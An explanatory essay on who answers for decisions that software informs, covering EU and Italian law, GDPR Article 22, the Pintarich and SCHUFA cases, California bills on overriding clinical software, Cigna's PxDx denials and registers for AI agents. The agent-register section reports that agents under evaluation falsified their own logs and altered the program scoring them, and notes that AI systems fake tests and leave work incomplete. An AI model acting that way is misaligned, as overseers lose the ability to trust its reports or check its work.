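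### Recording who decided

The EU's 2024 AI Act requires a record of who checked a system's output, but only for a small class of systems that identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a list of suspects. Article 14(5) forbids an organisation to act on a match until "at least two natural persons" have separately confirmed it, and Article 12(3)(d) requires the system to log who they were. EU or national law can waive the second check for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate.

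Making the two people check separately is sensible, since crews of two in the flight simulator were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. But the rule about logging names does not cover other decisions. The Act also classes software that helps authorities grant or withdraw welfare benefits as "high-risk" and requires it to keep a log of how it runs. That log could show the claim, the score and the time without showing which caseworker signed.

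Italy has a much broader rule that predates this software. Law 241 of 1990 requires every public office to put an official in charge of each administrative procedure and to tell the people affected who it is. If the head of the office assigns nobody, the head is in charge by default. The official gathers the evidence and either makes the final decision or passes the file to whoever has the power to make it. A superior who departs from the official's findings must give reasons in the decision itself.

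Requiring reasons only from people who depart from advice is easier to defend here than with the fraud score, because the person who must explain is the superior, who has more power than the official. The rule makes it harder for the superior to interfere with the official's findings.

Under Italy's 2025 law on AI (Law 132), public bodies may use AI only to support their decisions, and the person who decides "remains solely responsible" for them, so an official cannot blame the computer. "Solely" probably means only that the software is not responsible, because the Italian constitution already makes public bodies liable alongside their officials for violations of people's rights. If a court read the word literally, the official would be in a moral crumple zone, because the people who bought the software or set its threshold would bear no responsibility.

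British financial regulators hold named people responsible for areas of business rather than single decisions. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in March 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in her area, the regulator can punish her personally, but only if she failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position. Parliament had legislated to make managers prove they had taken reasonable steps, but in May 2016 it passed an Act that put the burden of proof on the regulators instead.

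In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined Carlos Abarca £81,620. He was TSB's chief information officer in 2018, when the bank moved its customers to a new computer platform and many of them could not get into their accounts. The regulator found that he had not done enough to ensure that the supplier was ready to run the platform. The director of the benefits agency would be in a similar position if she had relied only on the vendor's assurances when she bought the fraud software. A rule like the one applied to Abarca would cover her, whereas a rule about signatures on individual files would cover only the caseworker.

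### A letter in an official's name

In 2014 an Australian taxpayer named Pintarich received a letter from the tax office in the name of a Deputy Commissioner. According to the letter, he could settle his debt with a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest. He paid it, but the tax office later demanded more interest. It explained that an official had typed details into a template for bulk letters, and that the computer had produced an offer the official never meant to make.

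In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of three Federal Court judges agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision ordinarily requires that someone reach a conclusion by a mental process and that the conclusion be expressed outwardly. Nobody had concluded that the tax office should waive the interest, so the letter did not amount to a decision to waive it.

Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the law had to adapt to agencies that make decisions without any human mental process, and that an agency should not be able to disown an apparent decision because of what an official was or was not thinking.

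The dissent seems fairer to Mr Pintarich, who could not find out what the official was thinking. But the majority's rule does not always favour the agency. If a computer sent letters suspending benefits and no caseworker had considered the claims, a claimant might use *Pintarich* to argue that nobody had suspended his payment. The case establishes that an official's name at the foot of a letter does not prove that an official made a decision.

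Australian social security law avoids the difficulty with a legal fiction. It allows the head of the department to arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the head's own. The claimant can therefore appeal, but the head, who legally made the decision, has never seen the claimant's file.

### The signature that removes a right

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. They can also ask for meaningful information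 about the logic involved. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the organisation actually applied to their data.

Whether Article 22 applies depends largely on the word "solely". It applies if the fraud software suspends a payment by itself, but if the caseworker opens the file for six minutes and signs, the agency can argue that a human made the decision and Article 22 does not apply. A rule meant to protect people from automated decisions therefore gives an institution a reason to add a signature, which may leave the claimant with fewer rights than if no caseworker had been involved.

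He can still ask to see the data the agency holds about him and have mistakes corrected, and national law will normally let him appeal. But he can't have the other man's tax record removed until he finds out that it is in his file.

European regulators have tried to make it harder for organisations to escape Article 22. Their joint guidelines of 2018 require human involvement to be more than "a token gesture". The person must have "the authority and competence to change the decision" and must consider all the relevant data. Britain added a similar test to its data protection law in 2025, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it.

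In guidance issued in 2025, the Dutch data protection authority divides this test into practical questions about the reviewer, the design of the software, the working process and how the organisation manages all three. A reviewer may know too little about the system, have a confusing screen or be under pressure to finish quickly. The caseworker would fail at least on time pressure. She has the formal authority to change the decision, but her agency would find it hard to explain how she considers all the relevant data in six minutes.

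The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already applied the test to Uber in 2023. Uber had deactivated some drivers' accounts because it suspected fraud, and it argued that employees in a risk team had reviewed the cases. The court found that the employees' involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber had not explained, among other things, what qualified them to judge the cases.

The claimant therefore keeps his legal rights even if the caseworker signed the decision without properly reviewing it. But he cannot tell whether she did, because his letter looks the same whether she studied the payslips or just clicked a button, and he knows nothing of her targets. The GDPR requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it complies, which helps him if a regulator investigates or he can afford to sue. Otherwise he has to rely on the agency's own account.

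### When a score is itself the decision

The Court of Justice closed part of this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a bad score. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency gave only general information and argued that the decision to refuse the loan was the bank's.

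If the court had accepted this argument, the applicant would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the bank that made the decision could not explain the score, and SCHUFA, which understood it, had not decided anything. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract.

This shifts the focus to how much the score influenced the person, rather than whether she signed. Suppose loan officers refuse 396 of the 400 applicants who score below a bank's cut-off. A court would probably conclude that they draw strongly on the score. But the refusal rate would be the same if the officers had read every file carefully and found the score nearly always right. The judgment doesn't explain how to distinguish these cases, and a court would presumably need evidence about how the officers work.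 It is also less clear how the judgment applies to an agency that runs its own scoring software, since the agency then has no second organisation to shift responsibility to.

### Duties that survive human involvement

Lawmakers can also avoid the Article 22 paradox by imposing duties whenever software influences a decision, so that an institution cannot escape them by adding a person to the process. Article 86 of the AI Act takes this approach for many high-risk systems. Someone seriously harmed by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a person made it.

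California has taken a similar approach to firing people. Its governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. As the National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) explains, it has two levels:

- An employer may not "rely solely" on an automated system to discipline or fire someone.
- An employer that "primarily relies" on the system's output must have a person corroborate it. If the reviewer cannot do so, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

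The second level applies even though a person takes part in the decision. The employee must also receive a written notice. According to *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026), the notice must disclose that the employer relied primarily on the system, that a human corroborated the output, and whom the employee can contact. The contact might be someone in the personnel department who had no part in the decision.

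The law has two weaknesses. It does not define "primarily relies", and the employer will be the first to judge whether it primarily relied on the system. The law also lets the reviewer corroborate the output with the same data the system used. Suppose a company's software recommends firing a man for absences that belong to a colleague with the same name. A reviewer who checks the attendance data may find all the absences there and confirm the mistake. She would be more likely to discover it by talking to his supervisor, which the law permits but does not require.

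SB 947 is narrower than an earlier bill that would have covered most employment decisions, including hiring and promotion. Newsom vetoed the earlier bill in 2025 as "overly broad" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*).

Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, health insurers' software may not deny, delay or modify care on the ground that it is medically unnecessary. A licensed physician or another professional competent in the clinical issues must make that decision, after considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. The same part of the state's health code requires the insurer to give the treating provider the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for a denial.

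Letting the treating doctor call the reviewer and ask for her reasons is better than naming her by signature alone. A reviewer who has read only the software's output will struggle to give any. But the statute sets no minimum time for a review, which matters if an insurer has one doctor sign denials in bulk.

Requiring a person to approve everything can also waste her time. Newsom vetoed SB 903 the same day he signed SB 947. SB 903 would have required licensed professionals to review and approve AI-generated diagnoses, treatment plans and other therapeutic decisions in psychotherapy. Opponents complained that clinicians would constantly have to sign off on even routine AI activity, according to the National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* (2026). Newsom objected that the bill was too broad.

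### Authority to override

None of these rules gives the caseworker a right to reject the score. Article 14 of the AI Act comes closer by requiring the makers of a high-risk system to design it so that the person overseeing it can, among other things, "disregard, override or reverse the output". The design must also enable that person to understand the system's limits and stay aware of "automation bias". Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

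The duties would probably cover the benefits agency, but only from 2 December 2027, because in 2026 the EU postponed them for systems like this one. It postponed them until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices and lifts.

Even then, the caseworker may not benefit, because the Act requires somebody to have authority over the system but leaves the organisation free to arrange its own staff. The agency could give the authority to a supervisor of three hundred caseworkers and tell them to refer their doubts to him. This might be enough under Article 26 if he has the time and support to do the job properly. It would be little use to a caseworker who has noticed a wrong date of birth and cannot reach him.

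The Act also gives her no claim against her employer if it reprimands her for overriding the system. The Act protects people who report breaches of it, but rejecting a fraud score does not count as reporting a breach.

The Platform Work Directive, another EU law from 2024, goes further but applies only to companies that organise work through an app, such as ride-hailing and food-delivery firms. They must have enough staff to oversee their automated decisions, and those staff must have the authority to do so, "including for overriding automated decisions". The directive also protects these staff from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing this job. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account.

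Suppose an app flags a courier for letting someone else use his account, but the reviewer thinks he has just grown a beard. Under the directive, she must have the power to keep his account open, and the company may not punish her for doing so. If she closes it, the courier can demand written reasons, talk to a contact person who has the authority to discuss the case, and ask for a review. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law, so nobody yet knows how well they work. A company could still discourage overrides without disciplining the reviewer, by giving her so many accounts, say four hundred a day, that she has little time to examine each one.

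California's AB 1979, which Governor Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, does something similar for clinicians but does not protect them. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when software informs a patient's care. These providers may not use AI to independently perform clinical functions that the law reserves for licensed professionals. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

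An earlier version of the bill went further and would have required hospitals to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the software's output and that professionals actually exercised their own judgment. The California Hospital Association objected that this created an "accountability mismatch", because the hospital would be legally responsible for something that only the clinician could do. The association became neutral after the legislature amended the bill, according to its bill tracker, *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)* (2026).

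The hospitals had a point, since no employer can make a doctor think. But a hospital largely controls whether she is able to exercise judgment, because it sets her workload and decides whose permission she needs. The final wording therefore places the duty correctly. Its effect will depend on what "reasonable steps" means. A hospital might claim to have taken reasonable steps by telling its nurses that they may disagree with an alert, even if it then requires a signature from someone on another floor.

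### Punishing people for overriding

Senator Ed Markey introduced the *Right to Override Act* in the US Senate in October 2025, after hearing from nurses who could not override clinical software. The bill would create a legal right to do so. Any employer that uses such software in health care would have to let a professional override it "in a timely manner" if she judged this appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. The bill also covers people at insurers who decide whether to approve treatment.

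Under the bill, an employer could not punish a professional for overriding the software. Punishment includes a worse schedule, a bad performance review and losing the chance to work from home. The government could impose a penalty of up to $76,987 for each violation, and the professional could sue. Each employer would also need a committee on clinical software with at least as many ordinary staff as managers. In *Senator Markey Introduces Legislation Requiring Human Oversight of Health Care Decisions* (2025), Senator Markey's office lists three unions that support the bill, including National Nurses United.

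The bill's ban on punishment covers only people who override the software. A nurse who follows a wrong recommendation gets no protection, even if her employer chose the software and gave her no time to check it. If Congress passed the bill as it stands, clinicians who fear blame would have a new reason to reject advice, including good advice. That might help in hospitals that now punish overrides, but doctors already override most drug alerts, and many of those overrides are mistakes.

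The June 2026 version of California's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* would have barred employers from retaliating against a worker who cares for patients directly if the retaliation was "based solely on" the worker's having overridden the software's output or relied on it. Workers could have complained to the Labor Commissioner, a state official who enforces employment law.

AB 2575 would also have barred developers and hospitals from arguing in court that a failure to override the software was a *superseding cause* of a patient's injury. A superseding cause is a later event that breaks the chain between someone's carelessness and the harm, so that the careless person is no longer liable. For example, if software recommends ten times the right dose and a nurse gives it, the software firm might argue that the nurse's failure to override the recommendation was a superseding cause. California law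 already forbids developers and hospitals to argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, so under the bill they could not have used either argument as a complete defence.

They could still have argued that the nurse was partly at fault, because the bill expressly allowed evidence about how to divide the blame. That seems about right. If she should have noticed a tenfold overdose, she deserves some of the blame, but her mistake does not excuse the firm whose software recommended it.

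Both supporters and opponents claimed to be defending patients. The bill's author, Liz Ortega, argued that employers press health workers to defer to systems that may be wrong, and that the workers then risk being blamed for the systems' mistakes, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026). In *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, the nurses' union said it wanted to stop companies from scapegoating the human who used the tool.

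The opposing coalition included doctors' associations as well as hospitals, insurers and technology companies. In the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), it argued that the bill would let workers override potentially life-saving advice without review or supervision. It said a hospital could be sued for responding to a clinician's mistake with discipline or peer review, in which colleagues examine her work. The coalition concluded that hospitals would have no way to deal with someone whose overrides harmed patients.

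That conclusion goes too far, at least for the June version. The bill preserved a worker's duty to meet the ordinary standard of care, so a hospital could have disciplined a nurse for a careless override because the discipline would have been based on her carelessness, not "solely" on the override. Still, it is reasonable to worry that the hospital might have had to defend that distinction before the Labor Commissioner each time, and that some managers would have ignored dangerous overrides to avoid the trouble.

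The word "solely" was meant to reassure critics. When a committee of the state's Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses therapists and social workers, discussed an earlier version of the bill, members heard that it might shield employees from any professional accountability. The legislature then added "solely" and the reference to the standard of care, according to the board's *Bill Analysis* (2026).

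Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. According to *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, he wrote in his veto message that the "solely" standard was impractical as a test of evidence and that the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. He praised the bill's aims and urged the legislature to try again.

The first objection is a good one because an employer can nearly always find another reason to punish someone, which should also worry the bill's supporters. If a nurse rejects an alert and spends an hour writing up her reasons, her manager can discipline her for taking that long.

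The federal bill has a better test for complaints to the government. Its burden of proof comes from a law that protects whistleblowers in the airline industry. The worker must show only that the override contributed to her punishment, and the employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway. Somebody must still decide whether the override was medically defensible, so Newsom's second objection remains. A state could address it by having the commissioner consult the relevant licensing board.

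The table compares the protection these laws and bills offer someone whose employer punishes her for how she responded to the software's advice.

| Law or bill | Whom it covers | Protection for overriding | Protection for following | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Staff who oversee high-risk systems | None specifically | None specifically | Oversight duties apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |
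| Platform Work Directive | Staff who oversee platforms' automated decisions | Yes | Probably, if it was part of their job | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| Right to Override Act | US health professionals, including insurers' reviewers | Yes | No | Introduced October 2025 |
| AB 1979 | Licensed health professionals in California | None specifically | None specifically | In force from January 2027 |
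| AB 2575 | Californian workers providing direct patient care | Yes, if the override was the only reason | Yes, on the same condition | Vetoed September 2026 |

The benefits caseworker appears only in the first row, and only if her agency chooses her to oversee the software. Doctors and nurses can appeal to their licences, their unions and a long tradition of independent judgment. A caseworker usually has to rely on ordinary employment law, which may not help her if her contract requires her to follow her manager's instructions.

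### Keeping the names of people who override

The Right to Override Act would also require a hospital's policy to prohibit "the sharing of override data" on a particular professional, or on a group small enough for others to work out who is in it. "Override data" covers information about following the software as well as rejecting it. If only two nurses work on a ward at night, the policy would have to prohibit sharing even the ward's override rate for the night shift.

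This conflicts with much of the case for naming people. A decision record is useful because somebody can look up who decided and ask her why. The bill allows this in two situations. The hospital may tell a patient about a decision in his care, and it may disclose the data in legal proceedings over malpractice, negligence or a breach of the law. So a patient or a court could learn who overrode the alert. It is much less clear whether the head of the ward could find out before anyone was harmed.

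The answer depends on what "sharing" means, which the bill does not define. The bill does not forbid hospitals from recording the names. If sharing means giving them to another employer or a software company, the rule would do little harm. But if sharing includes passing them between departments, the rule could stop some useful work. For example, a pharmacist who reviews overridden drug alerts might be unable to find out which doctor to call.

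The bill's supporters have good reasons to want some secrecy. A manager with a list of nurses' override rates will be tempted to question the nurse with the highest rate, although her patients may be the ones the software assesses least accurately. The manager also couldn't tell from the list which nurses are good at judging when to override, since better and weaker bail judges rejected recommendations at similar rates. Nurses who knew about the list would try to keep their rates near the middle.

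But some clinicians override alerts dangerously, and a hospital that cannot link a clinician's decisions to one another will find out only after a patient is hurt. The bill lets a hospital review how well the software performs. That review may identify bad alerts, but it won't show that one doctor dismisses every warning about kidney function.

A narrower rule might keep most of the benefits of both. The patient's record would name whoever made the decision, as medical records normally do. Managers would see figures only for groups large enough that individuals couldn't be identified, and each clinician would privately receive her own results. A peer reviewer from outside her line of management could see the name if a patient was harmed or the same kind of questionable override kept recurring. The reviewer would judge whether the treatment was reasonable, and the clinician could not be disciplined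 for her override rate.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose nearly the reverse for AI laboratories, where the record would name anyone who overrode a warning and protect the person who gave it. But both arrangements protect the person who needs confidentiality because her employer would rather she had kept quiet. In the laboratory, this is a junior employee whose warning a powerful executive may override, and in the hospital it is a nurse who may override software that her employer bought.

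## How many decisions can one person answer for?

A reviewer who has no time to read the file can make little use of a right to override the software. If every case takes five minutes and she takes no breaks, she can review 96 cases in an eight-hour day. If one case in ten needs half an hour, the average rises to seven and a half minutes and she can review only 64.

An agency can improve on this by dividing a caseworker's time unevenly. The benefits caseworker spends six hours a day closing sixty files at six minutes each. In the earlier example, the software recommended suspending 5% of claims, so about three of those files would be suspensions. If she gave each of the other 57 files one minute, she would have about 100 minutes for each suspension, enough to telephone the claimant and compare dates of birth. She would miss some frauds that the software had also missed, but the agency could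 look for those by checking a sample of payments.

A person who signs sixty files a day can still review them properly by dividing their time well. But some institutions ask people to sign so many decisions that they could not review them all properly however they divided their time.

### 1.2 seconds a claim

In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described a system called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") at the American health insurer Cigna. The company keeps a list of the diagnoses for which it will pay for each test or treatment. Software flags claims that do not match the list, and company doctors sign the denials in batches. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

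That comes to about 100 hours of work. At five minutes a claim, it would have taken 25,000 hours, or nearly 80 doctors working full time for two months. One doctor denied about 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. At five minutes each, or 96 in an eight-hour day, they would have taken her about five years. Her name was on a letter refusing to pay for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then read his medical record and found the test justified, seven months after he had taken it.

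Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that these reviews take place after treatment and so do not deny anyone care.

A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that a batch of 50 claims took ten seconds, and the former executive who developed the system said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. The average of 1.2 seconds per claim would not by itself show that review was inadequate. A doctor who spends a minute on a batch of 50 identical claims has the same average, and a minute might be enough to notice that all 50 fail the same rule for the same reason.

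Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let some of their case proceed. Their insurance plans said that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system. The judge held that the plans' plain language did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also thought that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim could not even oversee the algorithm. The patients had therefore adequately alleged a breach of California's rule that only a licensed professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. (SB 1120 has since added its requirements for software to the same section of the health code.)

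A court must accept the plaintiffs' allegations as true at that stage, so the ruling does not establish how long any review took. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed two months later, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

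The judge dismissed the patients' claims for unpaid benefits. He also removed three of the six plaintiffs from the claims about PxDx because they did not rebut Cigna's evidence that the system had never reviewed their bills. By August 2026 only two named plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that on 30 October the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people. Under the stipulation's timetable, the two sides would keep filing arguments on this request until March 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

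Under the ruling, a patient may have a right to a doctor's decision even without a right to the money. If PxDx denied only claims that Cigna was entitled to deny, as the company maintains, the patients could still win on the complaint that they didn't get a doctor's decision.

### 48,700 lines a day

Programmers have a similar problem with larger numbers. Jarred Sumner, who created the programming tool Bun, reported in July 2026 that one engineer had supervised the porting of 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, or about 48,700 lines a day. (Porting a program means rewriting it, for example in another programming language, so that it still does the same job.) If the engineer could carefully read 300 lines an hour, he would need about 20 working days to read one day's output and most of a working year to read the whole port.

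Bodkin and colleagues expect volume to overwhelm human oversight long before AI writes code that experts cannot understand. They cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI already writes at least 75% of their new code. They also cite the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who said he barely looks at raw code any more.

People's ability to check may also decline as the work grows. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, AI help left developers who were learning a new programming library worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding bugs. This fits the warning in the Tech Policy Press commentary that people get worse at spotting errors as they come to rely on a system. An agency that times reviews in a new system's first week may therefore overestimate how much a reviewer will catch in five minutes a year later.

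The supervising engineer can't vouch for every line of the port. Bodkin and colleagues hold that whoever directed the work and accepted its results is accountable for all of it, however much of it AI did. On that view, his name on the port means that he chose the method, decided what would count as success and judged that the result met that standard. He could be asked about any of these decisions, and he could have made any of them badly.

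### Tests and samples in place of reading

People already answer for work they have not checked. For decades, programmers have taken responsibility for software whose machine instructions hardly anyone inspects. A compiler produces those instructions from the code they write, and they trust it because so many people have used it and reported its mistakes.

A port is especially easy to test, since the old program supplies the right answers. The engineer can run both versions on a million inputs and investigate every difference. He would probably find more faults that way than by reading half a million lines, because tired readers skip things. If so, insisting that he read everything would delay the program and make it less reliable.

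But such a test will miss mistakes carried over from the old program and faults that appear only with inputs nobody tried. Whatever wrote the code must also have no access to the tests. Bodkin and colleagues list faked tests and incomplete work among the known ways AI systems cut corners, so the engineer can't simply accept the software's report that its tests passed.

Decisions on insurance and benefits claims are harder to test than a software port, because there is no old program to check them against. Appeals do not show which decisions were right either. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, and those who do may have unusually strong cases or unusual patience.

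An institution can instead have someone carefully read a random sample of denials. If she reads 300 and finds none wrong, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the denials are wrong. For a doctor who signs 60,000 denials a month, that could still mean nearly 600 wrong ones a month.

Sampling is also poor at finding rare faults. Suppose the benefits software mixes up two people of the same name in one claim out of 2,000. A random sample of 300 claims has only a 14% chance of including an affected claim. A reviewer who suspected the problem could find it in an afternoon by checking claimants with common surnames. Somebody therefore still has to understand the system well enough to suspect such a fault.

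And however well a sample establishes the error rate, it gives no individual claimant a reason for the decision in his own case.

### Owning an instruction

In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. Until then it had paid for the test without reviewing any claims. According to a presentation that ProPublica obtained, officials estimated that the change would lead the company to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million. They acknowledged in the presentation that the denials would "create a negative customer experience", but Cigna added the test.

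A doctor could have spent a month on that one decision, reading the research on the test, asking specialists which patients need it and predicting who would wrongly lose cover. Doctors had much less to decide when they signed the 17,800 denials that followed each year. If the list was wrong, reviewing each denial more carefully before signing would have been a slow way to correct it.

Someone who signs a rule of this kind is accountable for a standing instruction. The benefits office's threshold of 75 is also a standing instruction. Rosenbacke and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents, programs that start on a schedule or a trigger, read new information and act on it. As they describe it, an agent stores its instruction but not the purpose behind it, and keeps running after the person who gave the instruction has changed jobs.

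They propose a register with an entry for every agent. If the benefits agency used an agent to look for suspicious claims, its entry might read like this.

| The register requires | The agency might write |
|---|---|
| A named owner | The manager who set the threshold |
| A one-line purpose, in the owner's words | Find claims where tax records and declared income disagree, and refer them to a caseworker |
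| No more permissions than the purpose needs | May read claims and tax records and refer a claim; may not suspend a payment |
| An expiry date | 31 March, unless someone renews it |
| A log that the agent does not write | The payment system records every referral |

The last requirement exists because an agent that keeps its own log can falsify it. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that agents under evaluation at OpenAI did so in July 2026 and also altered the program scoring them. For the other requirements, the researchers point to older practices, such as the power of attorney, which gives a named person limited authority in writing and can be withdrawn.

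Rosenbacke and colleagues also cite a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations had found unapproved agents running, while only one in five had a process for retiring them. A company that sells tools for controlling agents commissioned the survey, and Rosenbacke and colleagues call the figures rough. Singapore's voluntary framework for AI agents, published in January 2026, asks organisations to allocate responsibility for them clearly.

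The wording of the purpose matters. If the manager had written "reduce fraud", an agent that referred every claim would fit the description. With the purpose in the table, an auditor could check the log against the entry to see whether the agent had done something else.

The entry should also say what happens when the instruction expires. An agent that looks for fraud can safely stop on 31 March, but tenants suffer if an agent that pays their rent stops because its owner is on holiday.

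Renewals also take time, so a manager can have too many to review properly. If she owns 500 agents that expire every month, she has about 25 to renew each working day. She is likely to start renewing them without reviewing each one, as the Cigna doctors allegedly did when they denied claims. An institution could prevent this by limiting how many agents one person may own, or by letting harmless ones run longer before renewal.

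Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI laboratories to publish how long each new system took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. They worry about "review debt", which builds up when a laboratory starts on the next system before anyone has dealt with the problems found in the last. They do not claim that checking must be faster than building, or that a long check is a good one.

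The benefits agency could build up the same debt. The mistake about the claimant's tax record went unnoticed for eight weeks. If the vendor updates the software every month, the agency will have installed two new versions by then, and the engineer who investigates will be looking at a different version from the one that harmed the claimant.

### Green's case for institutional oversight

Ben Green goes further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and questions whether governments should rely on case-by-case review at all. He examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment when the software produces a particular prediction, such as the caseworker's judgment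 when she sees the 82.

These policies let a government use an algorithm on condition that a person can catch its mistakes, but most research suggests that people cannot do this reliably. He argues that the condition therefore leaves the algorithm's faults in place while making it look acceptable. As a result, a government may adopt a tool it would otherwise have rejected and leave a low-level employee in the moral crumple zone, taking the blame when the tool fails.

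The research on overrides suggests that people sometimes catch an algorithm's errors, but not reliably. Most of the bail judges did worse than their algorithm, while the call screeners in Allegheny County resisted many faulty scores. Both findings are compatible with Green's position, because he wants to shift the burden of proof to agencies rather than ban algorithms or human review. At present an agency can assume that its caseworkers will catch errors until somebody shows that they don't.

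Under his alternative, institutional oversight, an agency that wanted to use an algorithm in high-stakes decisions would first have to show in writing that the algorithm suits the decision, is trustworthy and respects fundamental rights. If the agency relied on human review, it would also need evidence that the review works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

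This would have been a good test for the fraud score, but an agency could pass it and then change the conditions. Suppose caseworkers catch four in five planted errors when they have thirty minutes per file, and one in five when they have six. If the approval required only "human review", the agency could allow thirty minutes per file in the trial and six in daily work. The approval should specify the time per file and lapse if the agency reduces it.

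Public approval is also a weak safeguard when the people affected are few or unpopular. Most voters will never claim housing support, and some might approve software that wrongly suspends claimants if it saves money. Green's first stage offers some protection, since an agency should not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights, even if a person oversees it. But that protection still depends on someone being willing to say that the algorithm violates those rights.

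Those who want a named person reply that if an agency writes a long justification, a committee endorses it and the public approves it, everyone involved can later point to the process. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every institution to name a person, and will not accept "the organisation" as an answer. They also ask for a date, a number that outsiders can measure, and a power to stop the system, one that someone has used or tested under independent observation.

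The two proposals are more compatible than this exchange suggests. Green objects to putting the burden on the person at the bottom, and his scheme would allow the agency to require a director to sign the justification. If she claimed without evidence that caseworkers would catch most errors, the signature would show whom to ask about it. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a record by itself only makes someone answerable: "If the record can change nothing, the name is decoration." The director's signature would have some effect if a public body could withdraw its approval.

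### Signer, owner and organisation

The table compares the person who signs a case, the person who owns the system and the organisation that employs them both.

| | Case signer | System owner | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can know | The evidence in one file, given time to read it | Error rates, test results and patterns of complaint | Whatever its staff have recorded, though perhaps nobody has put it together |
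| Can change | One result | The threshold, the list and the permissions | Staffing, targets, the supplier and whether to use the software |
| Can fairly be sanctioned for | Ignoring evidence she had time to see | Ignoring a known fault, or never looking for one | Losses its decisions cause, and workloads that make review impossible |

It would be unfair to blame the Cigna doctors who signed the denials for what was on the list, unless they helped write it. If the allegations are true, a doctor might still deserve criticism for letting patients believe that she had considered their cases. The company answers for having promised them a medical director's decision, and the patients sued the company rather than the doctors named in their letters.

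A case signer can answer for perhaps 96 decisions a day, and far fewer if they are difficult. A system owner can answer for a million if they all follow from an instruction she understands, so her limit is the number of different instructions. If she has studied one list of tests, she can defend it however many claims it affects, but if she owns 200 lists, she is in the same position as the doctor with a batch to sign.

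The system owner cannot, however, tell van Terheyden why he did not need a vitamin D test, because someone has to read his record to answer that. An insurer that relied on system owners would therefore still need case signers for the patients who object. If 5% of 300,000 patients appealed and a doctor spent half an hour on each appeal, the work would take 7,500 hours, less than a third of the time needed to spend five minutes on every claim. The other 285,000 patients would depend on the owner having got the list right. Since they will not complain, she would have to look for mistakes in their cases herself.
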